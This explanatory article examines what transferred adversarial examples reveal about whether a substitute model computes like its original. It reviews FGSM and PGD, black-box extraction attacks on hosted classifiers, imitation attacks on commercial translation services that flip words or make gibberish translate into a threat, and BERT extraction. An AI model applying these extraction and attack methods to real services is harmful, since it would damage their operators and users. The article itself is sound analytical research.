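# What transferred adversarial examples reveal about whether an imitator computes like its original

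## What are adversarial examples, substitute models and transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimisation against a machine-learning model, so that the model errs. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after a change too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial example built against one model often fools a second model too, even one whose workings the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transfer. Attackers exploit it by training their own model, called a substitute model, on the target's answers, building adversarial examples against the substitute, and sending those to the target.

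When the attack works, the copy and the target must have something in common, but it is hard to say what. The copy may compute its answers the same way as the target, or it may reach the same answers by other means. The two may also be alike only because they learned from similar data, in which case a model that never copied the target would have worked nearly as well for the attacker.

The original is the model being imitated. The imitator is a model trained on the original's outputs, and it is called a substitute when someone uses it to craft attacks. An independent model learned the same task without access to the original's outputs.

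### Building an adversarial example

A classifier takes an input, usually a long list of numbers such as pixel values, computes a score for every label in a fixed set, and returns the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. A neural network computes its scores with a chain of functions called layers. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) writes a three-layer network with input x as f⁽³⁾(f⁽²⁾(f⁽¹⁾(x))). The network's internal features are the intermediate quantities it computes and uses to reach its output.

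Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The training algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The same method, with the parameters held fixed, can calculate how the loss changes as each pixel of the input gets brighter. These rates of change, one per pixel, make up the input gradient. An attacker can use it to tell whether brightening or darkening a pixel slightly would raise the loss.

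An attack's perturbation budget, written ε, is the maximum distance allowed between the changed input and the clean one, and its size is set by convention. Under the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the length of the whole change, treated as a vector with one component per pixel.

The simplest attack uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

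x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the clean input, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the input gradient. The attack moves every pixel up or down by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack is strong because it changes many pixels at once. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, it shifts the score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

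Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π moves the input back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step has overshot the budget. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, so the path can bend with the loss. As late as 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Mądry and colleagues also restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar loss values but in different places, with angles of nearly 90° between them. A single image therefore has many adversarial examples for a single model, and they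 need not all transfer equally well. Which one the attack happens to find is part of any transfer result.

### Transfer, and how to count it

Someone crafts an adversarial example on one model, the source, and then tries it on another, the receiving model. An untargeted example succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted example must produce one particular wrong label, chosen in advance, and it transfers only if both models give that label.

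*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported transfer between neural networks. The researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. They then searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make a given network fail. Examples built on one first-half network fooled the other 26.2% of the time and the second-half network 5.9% of the time. The second rate is modest, since that network already misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. But when the researchers enlarged each change without altering its direction, raising the average pixel distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the larger size caused errors on only 2.7 to 2.8% of images. None of these networks had imitated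 another, so the first report of transfer already showed that it can happen without copying.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, later put the share of examples that transfer at anything from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models, the dataset and other factors. Part of the spread comes from how the transfer rate is calculated. It is the share of adversarial examples crafted on the source that also fool the receiving model, but researchers differ on which examples belong in the denominator. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, counts any input designed to cause a mistake as adversarial, whether or not it succeeds, so under that definition examples that fail to fool the source stay in the denominator. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep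 Neural Networks*, divide by only the examples that fooled the source, although the survey's glossary defines the "fooling rate" as the percentage of images that the receiving model gets wrong.

The choice can change a result by more than a factor of two. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained two copies of the image classifier Inception v3, A and B, from different random starting points. They altered 1,000 images to fool A and reported the results on B both ways.

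| Attack on A | Error of A on all attacked images | Error of B on all attacked images | Error of B on images that A got right when clean and wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Iterative, away from the correct label | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterative, towards the label A finds least likely | 100% | 32% | 13% |

FGSM does about 1.6 times as well as the least-likely-label attack on the first count for B, and more than four times as well on the second. The most likely reason for the drop from 32% to 13% is that Inception v3 misclassifies roughly 22% of ImageNet photographs even when they are clean. The count over all images includes those errors as successes for the attack. The filtered count removes every image that A misclassified before the attack, and B probably misclassifies many of the same ones. Clean accuracy also interferes in other ways. *TREND* (2020)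 notes that a more accurate source yields more adversarial images, and that more of them transfer to a more accurate receiving model, because there are more correct answers to change.

Transfer can be counted as a success whenever the second model makes a mistake, or only when it chooses the same wrong label as the first. The second measure is probably more useful for judging whether two models are alike, because they are less likely to choose the same wrong label by coincidence than to both be wrong. But the result depends heavily on which examples are counted. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier examples that had fooled a deep network, the classifier chose the same wrong label as the network 54.6% of the time. Among only the examples that both models got wrong, the figure was 84.6%.

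### The linear case

A pair of linear classifiers shows what a transferred example measures, because every step can be done by hand. Let the source have weights w and the receiving model weights v, and let each give the label "positive" when its score, w·x or v·x, is above zero. Take an input that both call positive. The most damaging change of Euclidean length ε for the source runs straight against its weights: subtract εw/‖w‖ from the input. The source's score falls by ε‖w‖. The receiving model's score falls by

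ε (v·w)/‖w‖ = ε‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The example transfers if this fall exceeds the receiving model's margin, meaning the score it had to begin with.

Suppose both weight vectors have length 1, the budget is 1, and the margin is 0.5. At cos θ = 0.6, the receiving model's score drops from 0.5 to −0.1 and its label flips. At cos θ = 0.4, the score drops only to 0.1 and the label stays the same. Either a budget of 1.5 or a margin of 0.3 would flip the label in the second case too. Whether the label flips depends on alignment, margin and budget together, so an observer who learns only that it flipped cannot recover the angle.

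A failure to transfer is just as hard to interpret. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√784 ≈ 0.036. The pair with a cosine of 0.4 is about ten times better aligned than chance, yet its transfer rate on inputs with this margin and budget would be zero.

The arithmetic also explains the jump from 5.9% to 43% that Szegedy and colleagues saw. Their original attack looked for the smallest change that would fool the source, so it stopped just past the source's boundary. If both models have unit weights and a margin of 0.5, such a change has a length of barely more than 0.5 and lowers the receiving model's score by about 0.5 cos θ, which is too little to fool that model if there is any appreciable angle between the two models' weights. Lengthening the change in the same direction makes up the shortfall.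 Only the length of the change differed between the two results, so the jump is not evidence that the networks had become more alike.

Transfer rates between two models can also depend on which model the examples were made on. The angle between w and v is the same in both directions, but the margins and the lengths of the weight vectors differ. In the 2013 experiment, 26.2% of examples made on the smaller first-half network transferred to the larger one, and 6.25% transferred the other way. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 image classifiers, reports a similar imbalance. Examples from the network VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but the reverse transfer was much weaker. The transfer rate is therefore not a pure measure of similarity between two models, since such a measure would be equal in both directions.

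Over a short enough distance, a neural network's loss is roughly linear in its input. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this to extend the calculation for linear models, replacing the weights with input gradients. For a small Euclidean budget ε, a transferred attack raises the receiving model's loss by about ε times the size of that model's input gradient times the cosine between the two models' gradients. A model with large gradients is therefore easy to fool with attacks from almost any reasonably aligned source model, however the two are related. The approximation has limits at the budgets used in experiments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found marked non-linearity even within a small perturbation of the input, and more of it along the FGSM direction than along a random one, so the cosine at the clean image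 is best treated as a first estimate.

Alignment can arise without copying. Goodfellow gives the example of two logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers, trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s. They end up with similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples.

### Three kinds of sameness

"The two models are the same" can mean at least three things, which a toy example can distinguish. Suppose each input has two pixels, and the two are equally bright in all the data collected so far. One model's score is the brightness of the first pixel, and the other's is the brightness of the second. The models agree on every observed input, but their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. An attack on the first model changes only the first pixel, so it doesn't affect the second model's score. Even perfect agreement on the observed inputs doesn't imply that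 the models will agree on other kinds of input. Goodfellow and colleagues described this gap when they compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, which is convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake at points that the data almost never reach.

Two models are the same in a stronger sense if they have the same input-output map, meaning that they give equal outputs on all possible inputs, including those no dataset contains. Adversarial examples help test this because they are inputs from outside any dataset. But they sample the possible inputs very unevenly, since they all lie close to real data, in directions chosen using the source model.

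Having the same internal computation is a stronger condition than having the same input-output map. Suppose one program adds two pixels and doubles the sum, while another doubles each pixel and then adds. They give the same output for every input, but only the first computes the plain sum along the way. Two models that share their whole computation must share the input-output map, and two that share the map must agree on the observed inputs, but the reverse doesn't follow in either case.

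Which of these is important depends on who is asking. A company may suspect that a rival has queried its model, recorded the answers and trained a copy on them. It has little need to prove that the internals match, since a copy with a completely different architecture is still a copy. It does need to rule out that the rival trained independently on similar data, and agreement on ordinary inputs can hardly do that. An agent whose choice depends on whether another agent reasons as it does has a harder problem. The decision it cares about is in the future, perhaps in a situation neither has met, so past agreement is weak evidence. If its choice depends on whether the other agent reaches the decision by the same steps, even identical outputs on every input would not settle the question.

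## How is a substitute trained, and how often do its adversarial examples fool the original?

An attacker who can see only a classifier's answers cannot compute its gradients, so the attacker trains a substitute and uses the substitute's gradients instead. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) described what they called the first practical attack of this kind on a remotely hosted neural network. Their attacker sees the label the original assigns to each input, but no probabilities, and knows nothing about the original's architecture or training data.

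### Choosing what to ask the original

Nobody can query every possible image, and random queries are little use. When Papernot and colleagues tried sending Gaussian noise, the substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the original was built for. Their method starts instead from a small seed set of realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit. The attacker asks the original to label the set, trains a substitute on the labelled images, makes one new image from each image in the set, and then repeats the process with the enlarged set. The rule for making a new image is

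x_new = x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)])

Here F is the substitute, Õ(x) is the label the original gave x, and λ is the step size. J_F is the substitute's Jacobian, a table of rates of change with one row per label and one column per pixel. The rule uses the row for the original's label to move every pixel by λ in the direction that raises the substitute's score for that label. Papernot and colleagues named the procedure Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The set doubles each round, so six rounds starting from 100 seeds take 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries.

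A label from the original is most informative where the substitute is likely to get it wrong. Suppose the original labels an image "bright" when its brightness exceeds 0.5, while the substitute's threshold is currently 0.3. A query at 0.9 adds no information because both models already label it "bright", but a query at 0.4 returns "dark" where the substitute predicted "bright", so retraining raises the substitute's threshold. With 784 pixels, the boundary between labels has an orientation as well as a position. Steps along the Jacobian test the orientation of the substitute's boundary because they follow the direction in which the substitute's scores change fastest. If the substitute relies on pixels that don't affect the original's labels, the steps will change those pixels without changing the labels, and retraining will tend to reduce the substitute's weight on them.

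The plus sign in the rule is a little odd, because where the substitute already agrees with the original's label, a step that raises the score for that label moves the image away from the substitute's boundary. In a later refinement, Papernot and colleagues reversed the sign of λ every few rounds, which sends some queries back towards the boundary. After nine rounds, a substitute network trained this way matched an original network on 89.28% of test labels, compared with 78.01% without the reversals. They attribute the improvement to less clipping, since repeated steps in one direction push images outside the permitted range of pixel values, and clipping then spoils them. The queries sent back towards the boundary may also contribute.

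The augmentation step has nearly the same form as FGSM, but it uses the substitute's score for one label instead of the loss. The attacker therefore uses most of the queries to learn how the original responds to changes in the directions the attack will later follow.

### A mediocre copy with a high transfer rate

Papernot and colleagues tried the method on MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted neural networks for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose architecture they never saw. They built one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They also trained a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign and attacked it with three substitutes. The table gives the results for FGSM, with query counts calculated from the doubling rule.

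| Original | Seed images | Queries | ε | Substitute's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | 150 from MNIST | 9,600 | 0.3 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, digits | 100 drawn by hand | 6,400 | 0.3 | 67.00% | 78.72% |
| Traffic signs | 1,000 (two substitutes) | 64,000 each | 0.3 on rescaled pixels | 71.42% | 64.24–69.03% across all three substitutes |
| Traffic signs | 500 | 32,000 | 0.3 on rescaled pixels | 60.12% | within the same range |

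The substitute built from hand-drawn digits misclassified a third of ordinary test images, yet nearly four in five of its adversarial examples fooled the original.

Part of the explanation is that the test was easy to pass. The transfer rate is the original's error rate on all 10,000 attacked images, so it includes the roughly 5% that the original would have misread anyway. Any wrong label counts. With ε = 0.3, every pixel can move by almost a third of the range from black to white. As ε grew, the original put more and more of the attacked images into just two classes, 4 and 8. At ε = 0.25, it already read 89% of the attacked 3s as 8s. An attack that pushes most images towards a couple of default answers doesn't need a detailed copy of the original's boundaries. The rate also depends heavily on ε. Against an original the researchers trained themselves, a substitute with the same architecture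 achieved 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5.

The rest of the explanation is probably that accuracy and transfer depend on different things. A linear substitute with exactly the original's weights but a badly misplaced threshold would mislabel many ordinary inputs. But its gradient would point in the same direction as the original's, so attacks built on it would work as well as attacks built on the original.

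Papernot and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement directly by comparing the signs of the two models' input gradients, pixel by pixel, over the 10,000 test images. A chi-squared statistic, which grows as the signs depart from independence, was between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, against 596 for random signs. Agreement was strongest near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and it increased as the substitute went through more rounds of training. But random signs are a weak comparison, because the gradients of two models trained separately to classify digits would probably also agree at the central pixels. The statistic also doesn't track transfer, since the substitute whose examples transferred best had the lowest value.

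Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated, because the least accurate substitute in their traffic-sign results transferred as well as the others or better. In their digit results, however, the correlation works out at about 0.88 across nine substitute architectures attacked at ε = 0.4. Most of that correlation comes from differences in architecture. The substitute with the original's own architecture transferred at 75.74%, five others with convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter across the whole image) at 61.17% to 65.95%, and the three without convolutional layers at 43.48% to 54.45%. Among the middle five, accuracy barely predicts transfer. Similarity of architecture seems to matter more, but the three substitutes without convolutional layers were also the least accurate, so the two influences are hard to separate.

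The same researchers also attacked an original that they had hardened by adversarial training, which adds FGSM examples to the training data as the model learns. With ε = 0.3 in both training and attack, 93.55% of the examples fooled the substitute but only 1.31% fooled the original. The substitute had learned from the original's labels but not picked up its resistance to small input changes, which is a large part of the original's input-output map near real data. A substitute trained on a limited set of queries can therefore behave very differently from the original in the regions where adversarial examples lie.

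With weaker hardening, at ε = 0.15, attacks at ε = 0.3 built on the substitute fooled the original 38.54% of the time, while attacks built directly on the original fooled it only 10.12% of the time. Papernot and colleagues call this gradient masking. The defence left the original's weaknesses in place but made its own gradient a worse guide to them than the substitute's. The cosine between the two gradients at the clean image predicts transfer for very small changes, but it would probably have been misleading here.

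### Transfer between unlike kinds of model

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the attack to models other than neural networks. The researchers used MNIST to train one classifier on Amazon's machine-learning service and one on Google's, and each reached about 92% accuracy. They then trained logistic regression substitutes with 800 queries, starting from 100 seed images and running three rounds of augmentation. At ε = 0.3, the substitutes' adversarial examples fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. With the same number of queries, the rates for neural-network substitutes were 87.44% and 84.50%. When the researchers periodically reversed the augmentation step and augmented only a random sample of images in later rounds, the rates across the two services were between 91.57% and 97.72% with 2,000 queries.

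Copying may have added very little to the Amazon figure. According to its documentation, Amazon's service also used logistic regression, so the substitute happened to be the same kind of model. Papernot and colleagues had trained five logistic regressions on separate portions of MNIST. None of these models copied another, yet their adversarial examples transferred at rates above 94% with the same ε. The Google figure is harder to judge because Google had not disclosed its technique.

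The study also tested how adversarial examples transfer between five kinds of model, all trained on the same 50,000 digits and none imitating another: a neural network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Examples built on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42%. The tree misclassified at least 47.20% of the examples from every source, including the neural network. Examples fooled the neural network much less often, between 0.82% and 38.27% of the time depending on the source. Some of this imbalance comes from the size of the changes. The attack on trees finds a nearby branch that ends in a different label and alters only the pixels tested along the way. Its average total change was 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the neural network, the logistic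 regression and the support vector machine.

"Shared features" are hard to define for models this different. A decision tree runs a series of tests, each checking whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold. A neural network passes weighted sums of many pixels through several layers. A nearest-neighbour classifier learns no intermediate quantities and returns the label of the most similar stored image. Nothing inside the tree corresponds to the output of a neuron, so the tree and the network can't share internal features in the ordinary sense. They can still depend on the same patterns in the image, such as ink in the gap that separates a 3 from an 8. This shared dependence describes only how their outputs vary with their inputs near real data, and the models may or may not compute those outputs in similar ways.

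The high transfer rates into the tree may reflect its fragility more than any pattern the models share. One test in the tree can flip when a single pixel crosses its threshold, so an attack that moves all 784 pixels by 0.25 could send an image down the wrong branch whichever direction it was aimed in. Two neural networks may still share more than a network and a tree do, but transfer alone can't establish this, because it also occurs between models with no corresponding internals.

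Substitutes also varied in how well they imitated a different kind of model. Neural-network substitutes matched a nearest-neighbour original on 85.67% of test labels but a decision tree on about 61%. Support vector machine substitutes matched a neural network on 11.98%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

### Imitating systems that process text

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so attackers swap words or letters and use the gradient to decide which swaps to try. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, applied this to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations and trained an imitator on the pairs. On news text, each imitator came within 0.6 points of the service it copied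 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

The researchers built each attack by replacing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They used the imitator's gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would affect the output, then ran the 50 most promising candidates through the imitator and kept the best. One goal was to turn a chosen word of the translation into its opposite. In a related example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence made Google's German version read "22°C". The other goal was to start from a sentence such as a threat and replace tokens until the English was gibberish but the imitator's translation stayed the same. This attack transfers if the real service also translates the gibberish into the threat.

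Of the word flips that succeeded on the imitator, 22% also worked on Google, 12% on Bing and 23% on Systran. For the gibberish attack, the rates were 17.5%, 14.5% and 11% respectively. These attacks are much less likely to transfer by accident than those on MetaMind, 84% of which transferred, because the translation service must produce one particular output out of an enormous number of possibilities, while any wrong digit counted as a success against MetaMind. A 20% rate here may therefore be better evidence that the imitator resembles the original than MetaMind's 84%.

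Wallace and colleagues also searched for a phrase that would disrupt Systran's translation of any sentence, and found that appending the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times did so. The new translations scored a BLEU of only 5.46 against Systran's original ones. Appending seven random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8 in two random draws. The damage therefore came from the specific phrase the imitator had helped to find, and not just from the extra tokens.

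Their simulations, in which they trained the originals themselves, let us compare output similarity with transfer. Two translation models that differed only in their random starting point scored 62.1 BLEU against each other. An imitator with the same architecture and source sentences as its original scored 69.7 against it. An imitator with a different architecture and different source sentences scored 63.2, barely above the two models that had not copied each other.

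The researchers then tested a defence in which the original returns slightly different translations, chosen to mislead anyone training on them. At its strongest setting, the similarity score between imitator and original fell from 69.7 to 53.5, below the score for two models that had never copied each other. The transfer rate of the gibberish attack fell only from 38% to 27%, compared with 11.5% between two models trained independently on separate halves of the data. The comparison is loose, because the altered translations themselves may account for some of the fall in similarity and the two pairs of independent models had different training data. Still, the results suggest that an imitator can keep some of its original's weaknesses even when their ordinary outputs are no longer especially similar.

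He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, studied classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. Developers fine-tune BERT by training the released weights a little further for a particular task. The originals sorted reviews by sentiment or texts by topic, and they returned a probability for every label. The researchers queried them with reviews or news articles from other collections and fine-tuned their own copies of BERT on the answers. They then created adversarial examples by putting typing errors in the words with the largest gradients.

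When the imitator was trained with as many queries as the original had training examples, the transfer rate ranged from 35.5% to 64.9% across four datasets. The rate was highest on a collection of blog posts, where the imitator's accuracy fell furthest short of the original's (88.2% against 97.1%). Five times as many queries raised the imitator's accuracy on that dataset to 92.8% and its transfer rate to 76.5%.

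The study's most useful comparison kept the imitator's design fixed and varied the original. On news topics, imitators built on the smaller version of BERT had an accuracy between 89.3% and 90.5% whichever original they copied, but the transfer rate varied much more. It was 47.5% when the original was also the smaller BERT, 42.7% for the larger BERT, and between 27.7% and 36.4% for originals built on RoBERTa and XLNet, two other pretrained language models. This difference can't be attributed to copying, because when both models started from the same released weights, they already had much in common before the imitator made its first query. The originals may also have differed in how robust they were to typing errors, which would change the transfer rate even if the imitators resembled them equally well.

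He and colleagues also varied how much information the original returned. When it returned only the winning label instead of all the probabilities, the imitators' accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 2.6 points, while transfer fell by 8 to 15 points across the four datasets. Since the starting weights and the queries stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that transfer depends on what the imitator gets from the original. But transfer is an imperfect measure of how much the imitator gets, because smoothing the probabilities, so that unlikely labels got larger shares, raised transfer on all four datasets without adding information.

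### What the older rates are worth now

These experiments date from 2016 to 2021, and their rates apply to the services, models and attacks of those years. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. By default, they crafted the examples on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 1,000 photographs with ε = 16/255, or about 0.06. They measured the share of attacked images that each receiving model got wrong. The receiving models included VGG-16, another convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another without convolution. ResNet-50 had not learned from either model's outputs.

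| Untargeted attack | Error of ResNet-50 (source) | Error of VGG-16 | Error of ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

The models' weights are the same in every row, so the similarity between ResNet-50 and ViT doesn't change. Yet the transfer rate between them ranges from 7.5% to 90.6% depending on the attack. Iterative FGSM fools its source almost every time but transfers worst. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the attack exploits quirks of the source that other models lack. MEF looks for changes that keep working when the image shifts slightly, and OPS adds random transformations and random perturbations while it computes the gradient. Both steer the attack away from such quirks. A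 high transfer rate alone is not enough to infer copying, because an attacker who used OPS on two models with no history of copying would get a higher rate than Papernot's group got from its copies of MetaMind's classifier.

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. OPS produced the chosen wrong label on ViT 13% of the time, while another method, L2T, did so 41.5% of the time.

Published averages also need careful reading. The benchmark's average column includes the source model, ResNet-50, and leaving it out lowers the average for iterative FGSM from 27.7% to 21.7%. One adversarially trained receiving model had an error rate between 39.7% and 49.7% under every gradient-based attack in the comparison, weak or strong. Most of those errors would probably also occur on clean photographs. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than the older VMI-FGSM, which they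 blame on unfair comparisons in earlier work. A transfer rate from an older paper may therefore depend more on its choice of attack than on its models.

Most of these researchers wanted to fool the original or defend it, so for their purposes it made no difference whether an example transferred because the substitute had copied the original or because both had learned to read digits. For example, He and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks, but not with a model that had never queried the original. Wallace and colleagues tried one such model against Google's translation system, and its examples transferred 8.8% of the time, about half the imitator's rate. But that model had learned from human translations, and they called their similar comparison in simulation "very rough". A matched comparison would need a second model with the same architecture, starting weights and training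 inputs as the imitator, but with labels from a source other than the original.

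## Could two models share every adversarial example and still compute differently inside?

Whether an adversarial example fools a model depends only on what the model outputs for that input. Two models with the same input-output map therefore share every adversarial example, however each arrives at its answers. It's less obvious how much two such models can differ inside, and whether those differences amount to different computations.

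### One map, two sets of activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, worked this out for a network split into two parts. The front part turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, called activations and written φ(x). The readout then takes a weighted sum of them, so the output is f(x) = w·φ(x). To build another network from this one, choose any invertible matrix Q, replace the activations with Q⁻¹φ(x), and replace the readout weights with Qᵀw. The output of the rebuilt network is

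(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x)

Q cancels, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input transfers perfectly.

Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation δ directly to the activations. The source's output changes by w·δ, while the rebuilt network's output changes by (Qᵀw)·δ = w·Qδ, which is generally different.

For example, suppose each network has two activations, the source's output is its first activation, and Q is a quarter turn. The rebuilt network then holds the same quantity, with its sign reversed, in its second activation, and its readout uses only that activation. Subtracting 0.5 from the first activation in each network therefore lowers the source's output by 0.5 but leaves the rebuilt network's output unchanged.

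Gupta and colleagues also calculated how much of the harm survives when Q is a random rotation or reflection. For a perturbation of Euclidean length ε, the strongest attack on the source points along w and changes the output by ε‖w‖. The transfer ratio R is the change in the rebuilt network's output divided by the change in the source's:

R = w·Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. (This is a ratio of harms on one attack, unlike the transfer rate, which is a share of examples.) A random Q sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)). At H = 768, a common width for a small language model, that is 0.029, so the rebuilt network typically suffers about 3% of the harm. Half the time R is negative,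 and the attack moves the output the wrong way.

Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, but their formula gives a slower decline, in which quadrupling H only halves the average. The chance of a large ratio does fall exponentially. Their bound puts the probability that R exceeds 0.2 in size below one in two million at H = 768.

### Ten classifiers that differ only in their random seed

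To look for the same pattern in trained networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They optimised the change against one, three, five or seven of the networks at once and then tried it on the rest. In some runs they changed the pixels, and in others the activations at one layer, which the remaining layers then processed.

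The pixel changes fooled the other networks about as often as they fooled the source, or slightly less often. The activation changes also worked on the source, but at most layers they had little or no effect on the other networks, although attacks at layer 1 occasionally transferred. A larger budget made the attacks stronger on the source, but neither that nor optimising against more networks improved transfer.

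The success of the pixel attacks calls for some caution because the budgets were large, from 0.25 to 1.0 under the maximum norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is a quarter of the range, and the largest would let the attacker replace the whole image. Changes this large might make the image really resemble the target class, and any competent classifier would then respond to it. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply, because ten networks that each make about 5% errors are unlikely to share exactly the same map. Still, the results are consistent with networks that behave similarly on images but store what they compute in different places.

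### Different features, or the same features in another order?

The activation attacks on the ten classifiers could have failed even if all ten had learned identical features, because those features may sit in different neurons. If someone shuffled the neurons in every layer of a trained network, moving each neuron's connections along with it, few people would say that the network now computes anything differently. Yet an activation attack built on the original would mostly fail on the shuffled version, because the perturbation meant for neuron 17 would land on a neuron that does something else. Nothing makes networks trained from separate seeds order their neurons the same way either.

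The same objection applies to the rebuilt network in the proof. Its activations contain all the information in the source's activations, in different coordinates. An attacker who knows Q can translate the perturbation from δ to Q⁻¹δ, which changes the rebuilt network's output by (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹δ) = w·δ and so does the full harm. The small transfer ratio therefore measures the attacker's ignorance of the coordinates at least as much as any difference between the networks.

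A fairer experiment would estimate the translation before attacking. The researcher could run ordinary images through both networks, fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other, and pass the perturbation through that map. If the map fitted ordinary images well but the translated attack still failed, that would be some evidence that the networks have different features. Gupta and colleagues applied their perturbations to the classifiers without translating them. They acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than random rotations, which this experiment would examine.

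Translation might also explain part of the exception at layer 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' activations have not yet diverged much there. The exception could also arise because a convolutional layer keeps the layout of the picture, so the top-left activations come from the top-left pixels in every network. Positions would then match across all ten networks even if the filter numbering did not. Early layers keep this layout in the most detail.

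A rotation of the activations preserves the network's input-output map only where the next operation is linear, as the readout is in the proof. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each activation separately, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Rotating the activations before a ReLU makes it cut off different information, and later layers generally can't undo the change. Where a rotation does preserve the map, it seems closer to a change of notation than a change of method. A stronger case needs two procedures that differ in more than notation.

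### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered a possible example in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks to add two whole numbers between 0 and 58, divide the sum by 59 and return the remainder, a task called modular addition. Each network learned to represent every number as a list of values, called an embedding, and the embeddings usually formed circles, like the hours on a clock.

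The researchers described one procedure, the clock, that adds the two angles. On an ordinary twelve-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network holds coordinates and not angles, so it has to multiply coordinates together, which the attention mechanism of a transformer can do. (Attention combines information from different parts of the input, with weights that depend on the input.)

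The other procedure, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On the clock face, 10 and 3, 0 and 1, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction 15°. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, on the same straight line but on the other side of the centre. To find the answer, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU layers can easily compute, but no multiplication.

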